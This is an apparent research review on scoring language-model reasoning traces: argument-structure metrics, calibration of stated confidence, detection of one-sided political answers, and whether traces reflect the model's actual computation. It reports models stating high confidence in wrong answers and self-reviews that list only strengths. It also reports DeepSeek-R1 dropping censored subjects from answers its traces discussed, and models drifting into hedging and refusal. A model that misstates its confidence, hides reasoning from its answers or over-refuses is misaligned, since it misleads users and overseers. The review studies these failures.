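Real model traces show a similar contrast. Kim and colleagues collected responses to 8,262 problems and compared two reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts. For the same problem and a similar length of trace, DeepSeek-R1 was 21 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 38 and 34 points. Reasoning models are generally more accurate on such problems, so someone choosing between models could take a high score for these behaviours as a sign of good reasoning.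 But DeepSeek-R1 also showed them more on harder problems, which it presumably gets wrong more often, so someone deciding which of its answers to check could take the same score as a sign of error.

Averages over whole tests can mislead in the same way. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small language model to label each sentence of a trace by its role in an argument. Six of the eight labels come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument: claim, evidence, warrant (why the evidence supports the claim), backing for the warrant, qualifier and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, cover remarks about the reasoning itself. The overall score is:

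TRACE = 0.7 × validity + 0.3 × coherence

Validity is the average degree to which each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations. Coherence depends on the order of the labels:

coherence = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

For example, evidence followed by a claim is a good transition, and monitoring followed by a qualifier is a bad one. A trace with 20 transitions, of which eight are good and two are bad, has a coherence of ½ × (6/20 + 1) = 0.65. If its validity is 0.60, its TRACE score is 0.615.

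Kim and Yang tested seven models on 39 sets of questions and found a correlation of .74 between average TRACE score and accuracy. They calculated it across 273 averages, one for each model on each set, so it partly reflects how easy the sets were. Qwen Turbo, for instance, averaged 0.620 on school mathematics, where it got 99% right, and 0.409 on a set of graduate-level history questions, where it got 40% right. When Kim and Yang compared right and wrong answers within broad subject areas, the right ones scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher on average. The correlation was also high for each model separately (.78 to .91), but this was again across sets of questions, so a user can't tell from it which answers within a set to doubt.

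Some differences in structure may have nothing to do with correctness. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) represents a trace as a network of claims joined by deductive steps. In one example, a model solved the same puzzle correctly twice, but one trace, described as diffuse, scored 0.059 on the paper's measure, and the other, described as focused, scored 0.362.

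### Several views or several attempts

None of these coding schemes measures differentiation on its own. Kim and colleagues' "perspective shift" is the closest in name, but they define it as a move to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach. Under that definition, a model shifts perspective when it turns from the shopkeepers' needs to the parents' needs, and also when it gives up on factoring an equation and tries substitution.

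They also asked Gemini to identify distinct "perspectives" in each trace, as though several people were talking. In one chemistry trace it found five, including a planner and a sceptical checker. To validate this method, they removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates and had Gemini estimate the number of speakers. Its estimates had a rank correlation of .86 with the true numbers. But a debate has several actual speakers, often with opposing positions, whereas a trace has one author and no known number of perspectives to check an estimate against. Success on debates supports using the method on traces only if the measure is invariant between them, which is in doubt.

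Another experiment shows that retrying can help a model without being differentiation. Kim and colleagues strengthened an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in a small reasoning model. The model's accuracy on the arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and its traces contained more shifts and conflicts and much more checking. In one puzzle, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. It tried many combinations, often introducing them with "wait" or "another idea", before finding (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). Solving such a puzzle takes persistence, but the failed combinations are not different views for the model to weigh.

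In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy*, the closest category to differentiation is exploration, a tentative search for a way forward, with words such as "maybe" and "suspect". It is one of eight sentence functions adapted from Alan Schoenfeld's theory of how people solve mathematics problems. GPT-5 was used to label each sentence of the traces with one of these functions, and its labels agreed well with those of human coders (kappa of .83). In 500 traces from five reasoning models, the share of the trace spent on exploration was the strongest sign of a wrong answer.

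The models were also right more often when exploration led to monitoring (taking stock of progress) or further analysis of the problem, and wrong more often when it led straight to verification or a final answer. The researchers interpret the move to verification as checking an idea before it is fully formed. These results are more informative than a count of "maybe", but they concern routes to a single solution. They also pool five models, so they may partly reflect differences in ability.

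TRACE has a label for rebuttals, which state when a claim would not hold. That is close to recognising another side, but the classifier found only 55% of the sentences that human coders had labelled as rebuttals. The overall TRACE score can move in the opposite direction from integrative complexity. TRACE gives a bare claim such as "the line will open by June" full marks for validity and a claim with a qualifier half marks, although a qualification often lifts a passage from 1 to 2 on the seven-point scale. TRACE also rewards evidence that leads to a claim, which is closer to elaborative than to dialectical complexity, since a one-sided argument can have plenty of evidence.

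### Connecting the parts

In *Cognitive Foundations*, the element called "decomposition and integration" means splitting a problem into parts and combining the solutions. A model that finds the area of an L-shaped room by adding two rectangles does both, but its trace would still score 1 for integrative complexity. The element's association with right answers in people and models is therefore weak evidence about integration in the psychological sense.

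Network organisation is a better match, because it links concepts through several kinds of relationship, much as a writer does when explaining how two dimensions interact. It was more common in wrong answers from both people and models, but the type of problem may explain this. Case analyses produced far more network organisation than story problems did. If people and models also got more of the case analyses wrong, network organisation would be correlated with errors even if it didn't cause them.

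Kim and colleagues' reconciliation code is the closest of these measures to integration. It covers passages that resolve or combine conflicting views, with wording such as "So perhaps both are true if". Gemini's counts matched a human coder's less closely for reconciliation (an intraclass correlation of .66) than for conflict (.86), which fits the earlier finding that integration is hard for automated systems to recognise.

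The evidence that reconciliation helps is weak. Kim and colleagues estimate that conversational behaviours and social roles together account for more than 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. But that estimate combines many behaviours, and it comes from comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones, which differ in many other ways. When the researchers trained the small model on arithmetic puzzles, questions and conflicts became more common as accuracy rose, but reconciliation hardly increased. The puzzles were a poor test of reconciliation, because two failed attempts to reach 75 give the model nothing to reconcile.

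Questions with genuinely competing views would be a better place to look. In *Cognitive Foundations*, the 28 elements were on average 2.4 times as strongly associated with success on design problems, case analyses and dilemmas as on well-structured problems such as calculations. On dilemmas, successful traces first identified the competing positions, then generated possible resolutions and worked out where each would lead. That sequence resembles differentiation followed by the beginnings of integration. However, many of these problems have no answer key, so "success" often meant that GPT-4.1 rated a response at least as highly as one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The association may therefore partly reflect the kind of model writing that GPT-4.1 tends to rate highly.

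## Does weighing more considerations make a model's confidence better calibrated?

A wrong answer given with 95% confidence can do more harm than the same answer given with 40%, so it matters how reasoning affects confidence as well as accuracy. Longer or more varied reasoning may bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. Separately, the style of a trace may indicate when the stated confidence is too high. Either could be true without the other, since lowering a model's confidence in every answer can improve calibration without showing which answers are wrong.

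### What the human evidence predicts

People who develop several reasons for one view tend to be more confident, while people who weigh conflicting views tend to be less confident. If models are similar, the effect of further reasoning on a model's confidence should depend on whether the model uses it to support one view or to weigh conflicting ones.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. The model recalled that the two were contemporaries in the early 1960s and answered 1961, with 75% confidence. The correct answer is 1969. Recalling more details about Serra's early career might have made the model more confident in 1961, while looking for reasons to prefer a later date might have made it doubt that answer.

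A change in calibration can also come from accuracy alone. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so:

change in calibration error = change in average confidence − change in accuracy

Suppose longer reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70% and its average confidence from 85% to 90%. The gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 25 points to 20, even though the model has become more confident. A researcher who wants to measure how reasoning affects confidence itself has to hold accuracy constant or adjust for the change in accuracy.

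### Longer reasoning

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five sets of questions. The models were typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The researchers then set two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, to reason at low, medium and high depth.

They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but their results are mixed. Calibration improved on average across all the questions. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high depth raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. If both figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence must have risen by about five points, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose faster. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and calibration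 error rose by much more.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every depth. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so calibration error equals average confidence, which rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. They compare this to a 2006 study by Shynkaruk and Thompson, in which people who had more time to think became more confident even when their answers stayed the same. However, the models' confidence in right answers may have risen just as much, in which case it would have been no worse a guide to which answers were right.

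*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard level, but high effort brought no further improvement (0.121). The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better calibration.

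*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash judges other people's confidence. The researchers gave the model statements from reports by the UN's climate panel and asked how confident the panel's experts had been in each. As the limit on reasoning rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. This appears to show much greater harm, but the model never estimated how likely its own answers were to be right.

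### Confidence before and after reasoning

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) found a large benefit from reasoning. Podolak and Verma gave a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 270 questions, mostly about facts and mathematics. They cut each trace off at a set length, and if the model tried to finish early, they added "Wait," to make it continue. When the model had to answer immediately, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than guessing. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%.

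Greater accuracy doesn't explain the whole improvement. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. Podolak and Verma suggest that the model has no ready-made estimate of its uncertainty, and that its confidence becomes informative only after it has written out some alternative answers.

Calibration was still poor. With reasoning, the model's confidence averaged about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. Since it was right 63% of the time, its overall confidence averaged about 89% (0.63 × 95 + 0.37 × 80), which is 26 points above its accuracy.

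Several differences could reconcile this study with that of Mei and colleagues:

- Podolak and Verma measured discrimination, while Mei and colleagues measured calibration error, and the two need not improve together.
- Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning at all. Even the lowest setting in the other study allowed some, so the models may already have gained most of the benefit.
- Adding "Wait," may push a model to reconsider its answer, whereas a larger allowance leaves it free to collect more support for the same one. This would fit the human evidence, but neither study checked which kind of reasoning the extra tokens contained.

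*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) held accuracy constant by comparing two confidence estimates for the same answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated their chance of solving a problem before working through it, then estimated the chance that their answer was right. Any difference between the two estimates therefore comes from confidence alone.

| Model and questions | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
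|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.77 → 0.70 |

Solving the problem usually helped or made little difference, but it made Claude's confidence clearly worse on logic puzzles. GPT-5.4's improvement on the same puzzles came almost entirely from a change in its general level of confidence, since its AUROC barely changed. In mathematics, Claude improved in both its general level of confidence and its AUROC.

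The confidence a model states after reasoning also leaves out information the model has. A probe that Xi and colleagues applied at the end of the trace had higher resolution and lower calibration error than the stated confidence.

There is less evidence about the models of late 2026, and no published study appears to have measured how deeper reasoning or self-review affects their calibration. The GPT-6 models that judged fabrications were still overconfident, but that study didn't vary how they reasoned. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. That result concerns its willingness to answer rather than the confidence it states.

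### Reviewing a finished trace

Mei and colleagues also tested whether a model could correct its confidence by reading its own trace. In a new session, the model received the trace and the answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. It could not change the answer, so accuracy stayed constant here too. The researchers used three versions of the instructions:

1. Think about the trace, including the confidence it states.
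2. Find flaws in the trace, including the confidence it states.
3. Find flaws in the trace, with the stated confidence removed.

On three difficult question sets, the first version slightly increased the average calibration error, and the other two reduced it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini improved, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

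On one chemistry question, o3-mini and Claude both gave wrong answers, with 95% and 90% confidence. o3-mini stayed at 95% after a neutral review. When told to look for flaws, it noticed missing steps in the argument and dropped to 75%, or to 80% when it wasn't shown its earlier confidence. Claude rose to 95% in all three reviews. Even when told to find flaws, it mostly listed things the trace had got right. This added reasons for its existing answer, which in people tends to go with greater confidence. A single example can't show that this is why Claude did worse overall.

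Models may also favour an answer because it is their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Overconfidence fell when the model's answer was presented as the user's. All three of Mei and colleagues' reviews described the trace as the work of "a model", which may have had a similar effect. But the neutral review didn't improve average calibration despite this wording, so the instruction to find flaws probably made a difference.

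### Considering the opposite

No published study appears to have tested whether models are better calibrated when told to argue both sides of a question, or to consider why their answer might be wrong before settling on it. The closest test comes from software engineering, where the instruction applied to finished work.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 programming tasks. A second copy of each model then examined each proposed fix and estimated the chance that it was correct. Under ordinary instructions, these reviewers were very overconfident. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of its fixes worked.

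Other reviewers had to search for bugs before giving an estimate. In one task, the fix, which failed, added a field to a list so that a library catalogue would display the field. The ordinary reviewer thought the change looked sensible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

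Bug-hunting lowered calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The researchers also checked whether confidence fell more for fixes that failed than for fixes that worked.

| Model | Fall for working fixes | Fall for failed fixes | AUROC, ordinary → bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
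| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

GPT's confidence fell both for fixes that worked and for fixes that failed. Rescaling its ordinary estimates to match known outcomes gave much better calibration, with an error of 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's confidence seemed to fall more for the fixes that failed, but with only 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant. The bug-hunting reviewers also took almost twice as many steps, so some of the benefit may have come from investigating more rather than from looking for opposing evidence.

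A model can become less confident during a task without being more likely to fail. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude to estimate its chance of success partway through tasks, its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way in to 17% at three-quarters. This reduced its calibration error from 0.31 to 0.21, since only 27% of its attempts succeeded. But confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, and the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Judged by calibration error alone, the later estimates would seem more useful, even though they were worse at distinguishing successes from failures.

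Another way to bring in rival views is to ask a model for several possible answers. Mei and colleagues had models list their five best guesses, with a probability for each, before giving a final answer. Calibration error fell for o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, with little change in accuracy, but Claude became less accurate and less well calibrated. Listing guesses resembles differentiation only loosely, because a model can list five answers without considering what supports any of them.

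Models can also give too much weight to opposing views. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that advice disagreeing with a language model's first answer changed its confidence more than advice agreeing with it, and that the changes did not follow the pattern expected from Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence). Prompting an overconfident model to consider the opposite could therefore make it underconfident.

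### Phrases that go with confidence

A style score could still be useful if certain expressions were signs that a model was too confident. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for such expressions in traces from seven open-weight models, using 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They ended each trace with "So, the answer is" and recorded the model's probability for its chosen option, which is a different measure from stated confidence. They then used regression to predict this probability from the words and phrases of up to five words in the trace, with a penalty that gives most phrases a weight of zero.

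In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the link between a word and the model's confidence depended on context. "Perhaps" and "stuck" were associated with lower confidence, but some longer phrases containing "perhaps" or "hmm" were associated with higher confidence. Other words probably indicated the type of question. For example, "subtract" and "km upstream", which were associated with low confidence, are typical of the mathematics problems in one of the five question sets. The length of a trace had no effect on confidence.

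Phrases that predicted confidence often had little connection with accuracy. A phrase that predicts higher confidence without a matching rise in accuracy could help detect overconfidence. But Ozaki and colleagues fitted separate equations for confidence and accuracy, and did not test whether a phrase predicted errors among answers given with the same confidence.

They tested whether the phrases cause overconfidence. Telling the models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence lowered calibration error in six of the seven models. But telling them to use those phrases also lowered it in five of the seven, which is hard to explain if the phrases were causing overconfidence. Perhaps any instruction about wording changes how a model reasons. In one small model, Phi-4 mini, the instruction to use the phrases cut calibration error from 0.285 to 0.132, while accuracy fell from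 66% to about 25%.

A test without such instructions gives somewhat better support for a causal effect. When the researchers made the phrases less likely during generation, calibration error fell in several models and accuracy generally did not fall. Banning the phrases completely did not help consistently and greatly reduced accuracy in some models.

### Whether uncertainty words keep their meaning

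A score that treats "perhaps" as a sign of low confidence works only if the model uses the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated the confidence behind each sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many did not contradict it. If eight of ten sampled answers do not contradict a sentence that begins "I think", the model's confidence in that sentence is 80%. Averaging over all sentences with "I think" gives the confidence the phrase usually expresses.

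These averages were fairly stable within a set of questions. When the researchers used an expression's average from one part of a set to predict the confidence behind it in the rest, the typical error was 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. When they predicted confidence in a different set, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 points to 26.

The models also distinguished little between expressions. Most seemed to rank them in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between question sets was .88 when unhedged sentences counted as a separate category, and only .27 when they were excluded.

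Whether a model hedges is therefore a more dependable signal than which hedge it uses. This fits the *SELFDOUBT* finding that answers were usually right when the trace contained no hedging. But Liu and Cohan studied the wording of answers, not traces, and told the models to use an uncertainty expression when unsure. Models may use the same words differently in a trace, where "perhaps" can introduce an idea the model is about to test.

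## Can the measures detect one-sided answers?

Researchers can measure error and calibration only on questions with known answers. On other questions, such as whether voting should be compulsory, a model may give only one side. A complexity score seems well suited to detecting one-sided answers because it reflects whether a text recognises more than one view. No published study appears to have compared complexity scores with ratings of one-sidedness in model answers, so the evidence comes from the scoring rules and other tests of political balance.

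### Questions without an answer key

A question is contested if informed people disagree about it even when they have the same evidence. For example, two people can accept the same turnout figures from countries with compulsory voting and still disagree about whether voting should be compulsory, because one cares more about equal representation and the other about the freedom to stay at home. An answer to a contested question is one-sided if it presents only one of the main views, or mentions the others only to dismiss them.

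A user may want only one side, for example when preparing for a debate. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts "asymmetric coverage" as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for just one.

Contested questions have no answer key, because writing one would mean settling the dispute, or at least deciding how much attention each view deserves. Researchers rely on judgement instead. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Human raters also disagree about individual texts. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had two people judge where English passages written by models fell between arguing for a position and arguing against it. The raters' chance-corrected agreement was only .60.

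### Why differentiation looks like a natural detector

A text scores 1 on the seven-point scale if its writer recognises no legitimate view but their own. Mentioning an opponent doesn't raise the score, because Suedfeld and colleagues require at least two viewpoints that the writer treats as legitimate. The University of British Columbia guidelines give a 1 to a practice passage that dismisses every other point of view and to a passage that opens with a straw man. A human coder would therefore give a 1 to "Some people object, but they have never thought about it", although a program that counts "but" might score it higher.

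One-sided texts can still score well through elaborative complexity. In one practice passage, the writer says "we could not vote against" a resolution because it is moderate, its terms are reasonable, and it puts recent events in context. The passage contains nothing against the resolution but scores 4. Another passage scores 3 just for describing a situation as both "hopeless" and "highly explosive". A score for dialectical complexity alone would avoid some of these mistakes.

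### Four answers to two questions

The measures have a larger problem with questions that the evidence has settled. Here are two invented answers about compulsory voting and two about whether the measles vaccine causes autism.

> One-sided: Voting should be compulsory. Everyone has to obey the law, so everyone should help choose who makes it. The only people who object are too lazy to walk to a polling station.

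> Balanced: Compulsory voting gives politicians a reason to listen to poorer and younger people, who otherwise vote less. It also forces people who object on principle to take part. A heavier fine raises turnout but puts more pressure on objectors, so a small fine with an exemption would protect their choice but reduce turnout a little.

> Firm: No. Large studies have found that vaccinated and unvaccinated children are equally likely to develop autism. There is no doubt about it.

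> Falsely balanced: Large studies have found no link, but many parents noticed the first signs of autism soon after an injection. Studies measure averages, which miss things parents see in their own child. The answer therefore depends on how you weigh the two kinds of evidence.

| Answer | Probable score | Suitable for the question? |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, on voting | 1 | No |
| Balanced, on voting | 5 | Yes |
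| Firm, on the vaccine | 1 | Yes |
| Falsely balanced, on the vaccine | 5 | No |

False balance means presenting two views as comparably well supported when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. Signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children receive this vaccine, so many parents would see them soon after an injection even if the two were unrelated. The falsely balanced answer leaves this out, but it separates two kinds of evidence and explains how they relate, which is all the scale requires. The firm answer scores 1 partly because of its last sentence, since the guidelines treat "there is no doubt" as a clear sign of a 1 whether or not the evidence justifies the phrase.

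Suppose a researcher uses low complexity as a warning that an answer is unsuitable. Comparing each unsuitable answer in the table with each suitable one gives four pairs. The score ranks the voting pair correctly and the vaccine pair the wrong way round, and the other two pairs are ties:

AUROC = (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.5

If all answers followed these four patterns and were unsuitable equally often on contested and uncontested questions, the AUROC would equal the share of questions that are contested. The same measure would therefore score 0.8 on a set with 80% contested questions but 0.5, which is no better than guessing, on an evenly split set.

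Before the American Civil War, moderates who opposed slavery but wanted to preserve the Union scored higher than both radical abolitionists and slavery's supporters. Suedfeld and colleagues point out that the moderates accurately predicted the losses that the abolitionists' demands would bring, yet most observers today applaud the abolitionists. A low score did not distinguish abolitionists from slavery's defenders. Politicians at the time also treated slavery as a contested question, which hardly anyone would do now.

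A language model used as a scorer might partly hide the problem. If its training data included the evidence on vaccines, it may give the falsely balanced answer a lower score. That would make it better at detecting false balance but worse at measuring complexity. Suedfeld and colleagues warn of a similar effect in human coders, whose reactions to the content may influence their scores.

### When the trace and the answer differ

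A model could weigh equal representation against freedom of choice in its trace and then answer only, "Yes, voting should be compulsory." The trace would score 5 and the answer 1. A balanced answer might also follow a trace that shows no differentiation, such as "The user wants an overview, so list the usual arguments." Scoring only the traces would therefore miss the one-sided answer and wrongly identify the balanced one as one-sided.

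Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found a related mismatch in DeepSeek-R1. They asked it in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had censored. Twelve requests produced an error or a blank reply. In 72 other cases, the trace contained at least one keyword from the request but the answer contained none. This never happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China. Keywords show only that the trace stayed on the subject, not that the model weighed several views. The model also dates from early 2025. Still, a user who saw only the answers would have missed material in the traces.

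In research on social stereotypes, *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) found that correct answers sometimes followed traces with one or two biased steps, which the model noticed and rejected in some cases. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) found a correlation below .6 between bias in the trace and bias in the answer for every model and type of bias, so bias in the trace accounted for less than 36% of the variation in answer bias. The relationship may differ for political balance, but these results support scoring traces and answers separately.

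Psychologists face a similar choice between leaders' private papers and their public statements. Suedfeld and colleagues list five studies that tested whether leaders simplified only their public statements before wars and similar conflicts. Two found that they did, and three did not. For models, a large gap between the trace's score and the answer's score could be a reason to check whether the answer left out a view, even if the trace doesn't show how the model reached that answer.

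### Tests that compare pairs of answers

Anthropic published a test in November 2025 that gives a model opposite requests on the same subject. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and then to argue that the law weakens it. The model is even-handed if it handles both requests with similar depth and engagement. According to Fortune (2025), the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

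Even-handedness doesn't require differentiation. Two essays that argue opposite sides without any concessions would each score 1 for complexity, but the pair would be perfectly even-handed. A separate part of the test, called opposing perspectives, is much closer to differentiation because it checks whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments, with words such as "however" and "although". Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, acknowledges opposing perspectives in political discussions substantially more often than Opus 4.7.

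Amayuelas and colleagues applied the paired method to 11 models in 16 languages. A judge model graded 12,318 pairs on 14 topics and rated 14.5% of them uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change scored worst, with 60% to 75% of pairs rated even-handed. The overall even-handed share depended heavily on the judge, ranging from about 86% to 97% when three judge models graded the same pairs, but the same topics scored worst with all three.

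In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler differences. Models answered matching requests about counterparts such as socialism and capitalism, and a judge compared the two answers for 38 rhetorical techniques. In one pair, GPT-5.5 blamed Christianity itself for various harms but attributed those linked to Islam mostly to extremists, governments or particular interpretations. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's paired requests and 38% for consistent rhetoric, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and 41%. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a model can evidently help both sides about equally and still describe them differently.

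### Tests that grade one answer at a time

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for asymmetric coverage and four other kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common problems. OpenAI's reference answers also scored above zero.

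*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rule on 168 debate questions. A model labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral, and the answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against. Among systems that research a question on the web and write a long report, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. An answer counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and expressed the highest of five levels of confidence. This applied to 15.2% of GPT-5's answers and none of Copilot's, so Copilot was less assertive despite being one-sided more often.

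The rule favours long answers because one opposing sentence is enough to pass. GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements, while Copilot's averaged 37. Some questions also ask for one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", so an answer that does as the user asks could fail this rule but pass under OpenAI's definition.

Another approach places answers on a scale between two positions. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a judge model gives a 1 to answers that present only the first side, a 5 to answers that present only the second, and a 2 to answers that mostly support the first but briefly mention the second. This scale shows which side an answer favors. A complexity score does not, since equally dogmatic answers for and against compulsory voting would both score 1 for complexity.

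Answers that mention both sides can also favour one of them. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test of six models in which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both perspectives in 93% of cases and GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes a re-run under more realistic conditions that found no large effect. Claude and Gemini carefully presented both sides, but their answers often showed some preference for centre-left views. Emphasis can favour one side without changing an answer's structure. "The speech was popular but misleading" and "The speech was misleading but popular" would get the same complexity score.

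The following table compares these measures with complexity scoring.

| Measure | What the judge examines | Closest part of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, even-handedness | Answers to two opposite requests | None |
| Anthropic, opposing perspectives | Counterarguments in an answer | Differentiation |
| Phan and colleagues, consistent rhetoric | Wording of answers about two counterparts | None |
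| OpenAI, asymmetric coverage | Views that an answer omits or plays down | Differentiation, where the question calls for it |
| Venkit and colleagues, one-sided answer | Statements for and against | Differentiation, even if the answer dismisses one side |

### What a complexity score could add

None of these measures scores integration. An answer that lists three arguments for compulsory voting and three against would pass most of them without explaining how the arguments bear on one another. On a complexity scale, that list would score 3, and an answer that explains the trade-off would score 5. The difference matters because models can appear balanced by being cautious about everything. Phan and colleagues found that training a model only for consistent rhetoric pushed it towards hedging, refusing and presenting both sides instead of answering helpfully.

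Complexity scores could also be compared across paired answers. If a model's criticisms of one party averaged 3 and its criticisms of the rival party averaged 1.5, the first set would contain qualifications that the second lacked. The comparison would need many answers. Amayuelas and colleagues measured where neutral passages stood between the two sides and found that 88% of the variation was among differently worded requests to the same model, in the same language and on the same topic.

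The dialectical complexity score doesn't measure content, so before using it on single answers, someone has to decide whether the question is contested and whether the user asked for one side. If the question is contested and the user didn't ask for one side, a low score is a reason to check the answer for missing views. If the evidence has settled the question, a high score may be a sign of false balance.

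Many questions need to be divided into settled and contested parts before the answers are scored. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, the requests about climate change asked models to support or oppose environmental policies. It is settled that emissions warm the planet, but people disagree about how much to spend on cutting them. A good answer would be firm about the warming and balanced about the spending, so a single score for the whole answer could hide a failure on either part.

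## Does the stated reasoning reflect the computation behind the answer?

Psychologists faced this problem with politicians long before models wrote traces. A candidate who gives simple speeches may think in simple terms, or may have decided that simple speeches win votes. Tetlock's 1981 paper on how presidents' rhetoric changes after elections names both possibilities in its title, "Impression management or cognitive adjustment". Impression management means that speakers choose how complex to sound, while cognitive adjustment means that their thinking changes, perhaps because a president has to face trade-offs that a candidate can ignore. Scientific American's *Your Favorite Candidate Speaks Simplistically*, which cites the paper, predicted that the 2016 candidates would probably drop their simple language after the election, a change that would fit either explanation.

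Private speech offers a better test. Tetlock (1984), in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, scored confidential interviews with 89 members of parliament. Moderate socialists scored higher than moderate conservatives, who scored higher than extremists on either side. Electioneering can't easily explain these differences because voters weren't listening, although the politicians may still have wanted to impress the interviewer.

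Even sincere people can be wrong about what caused their judgement. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people sometimes don't realise that something they saw or heard affected their response. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes.

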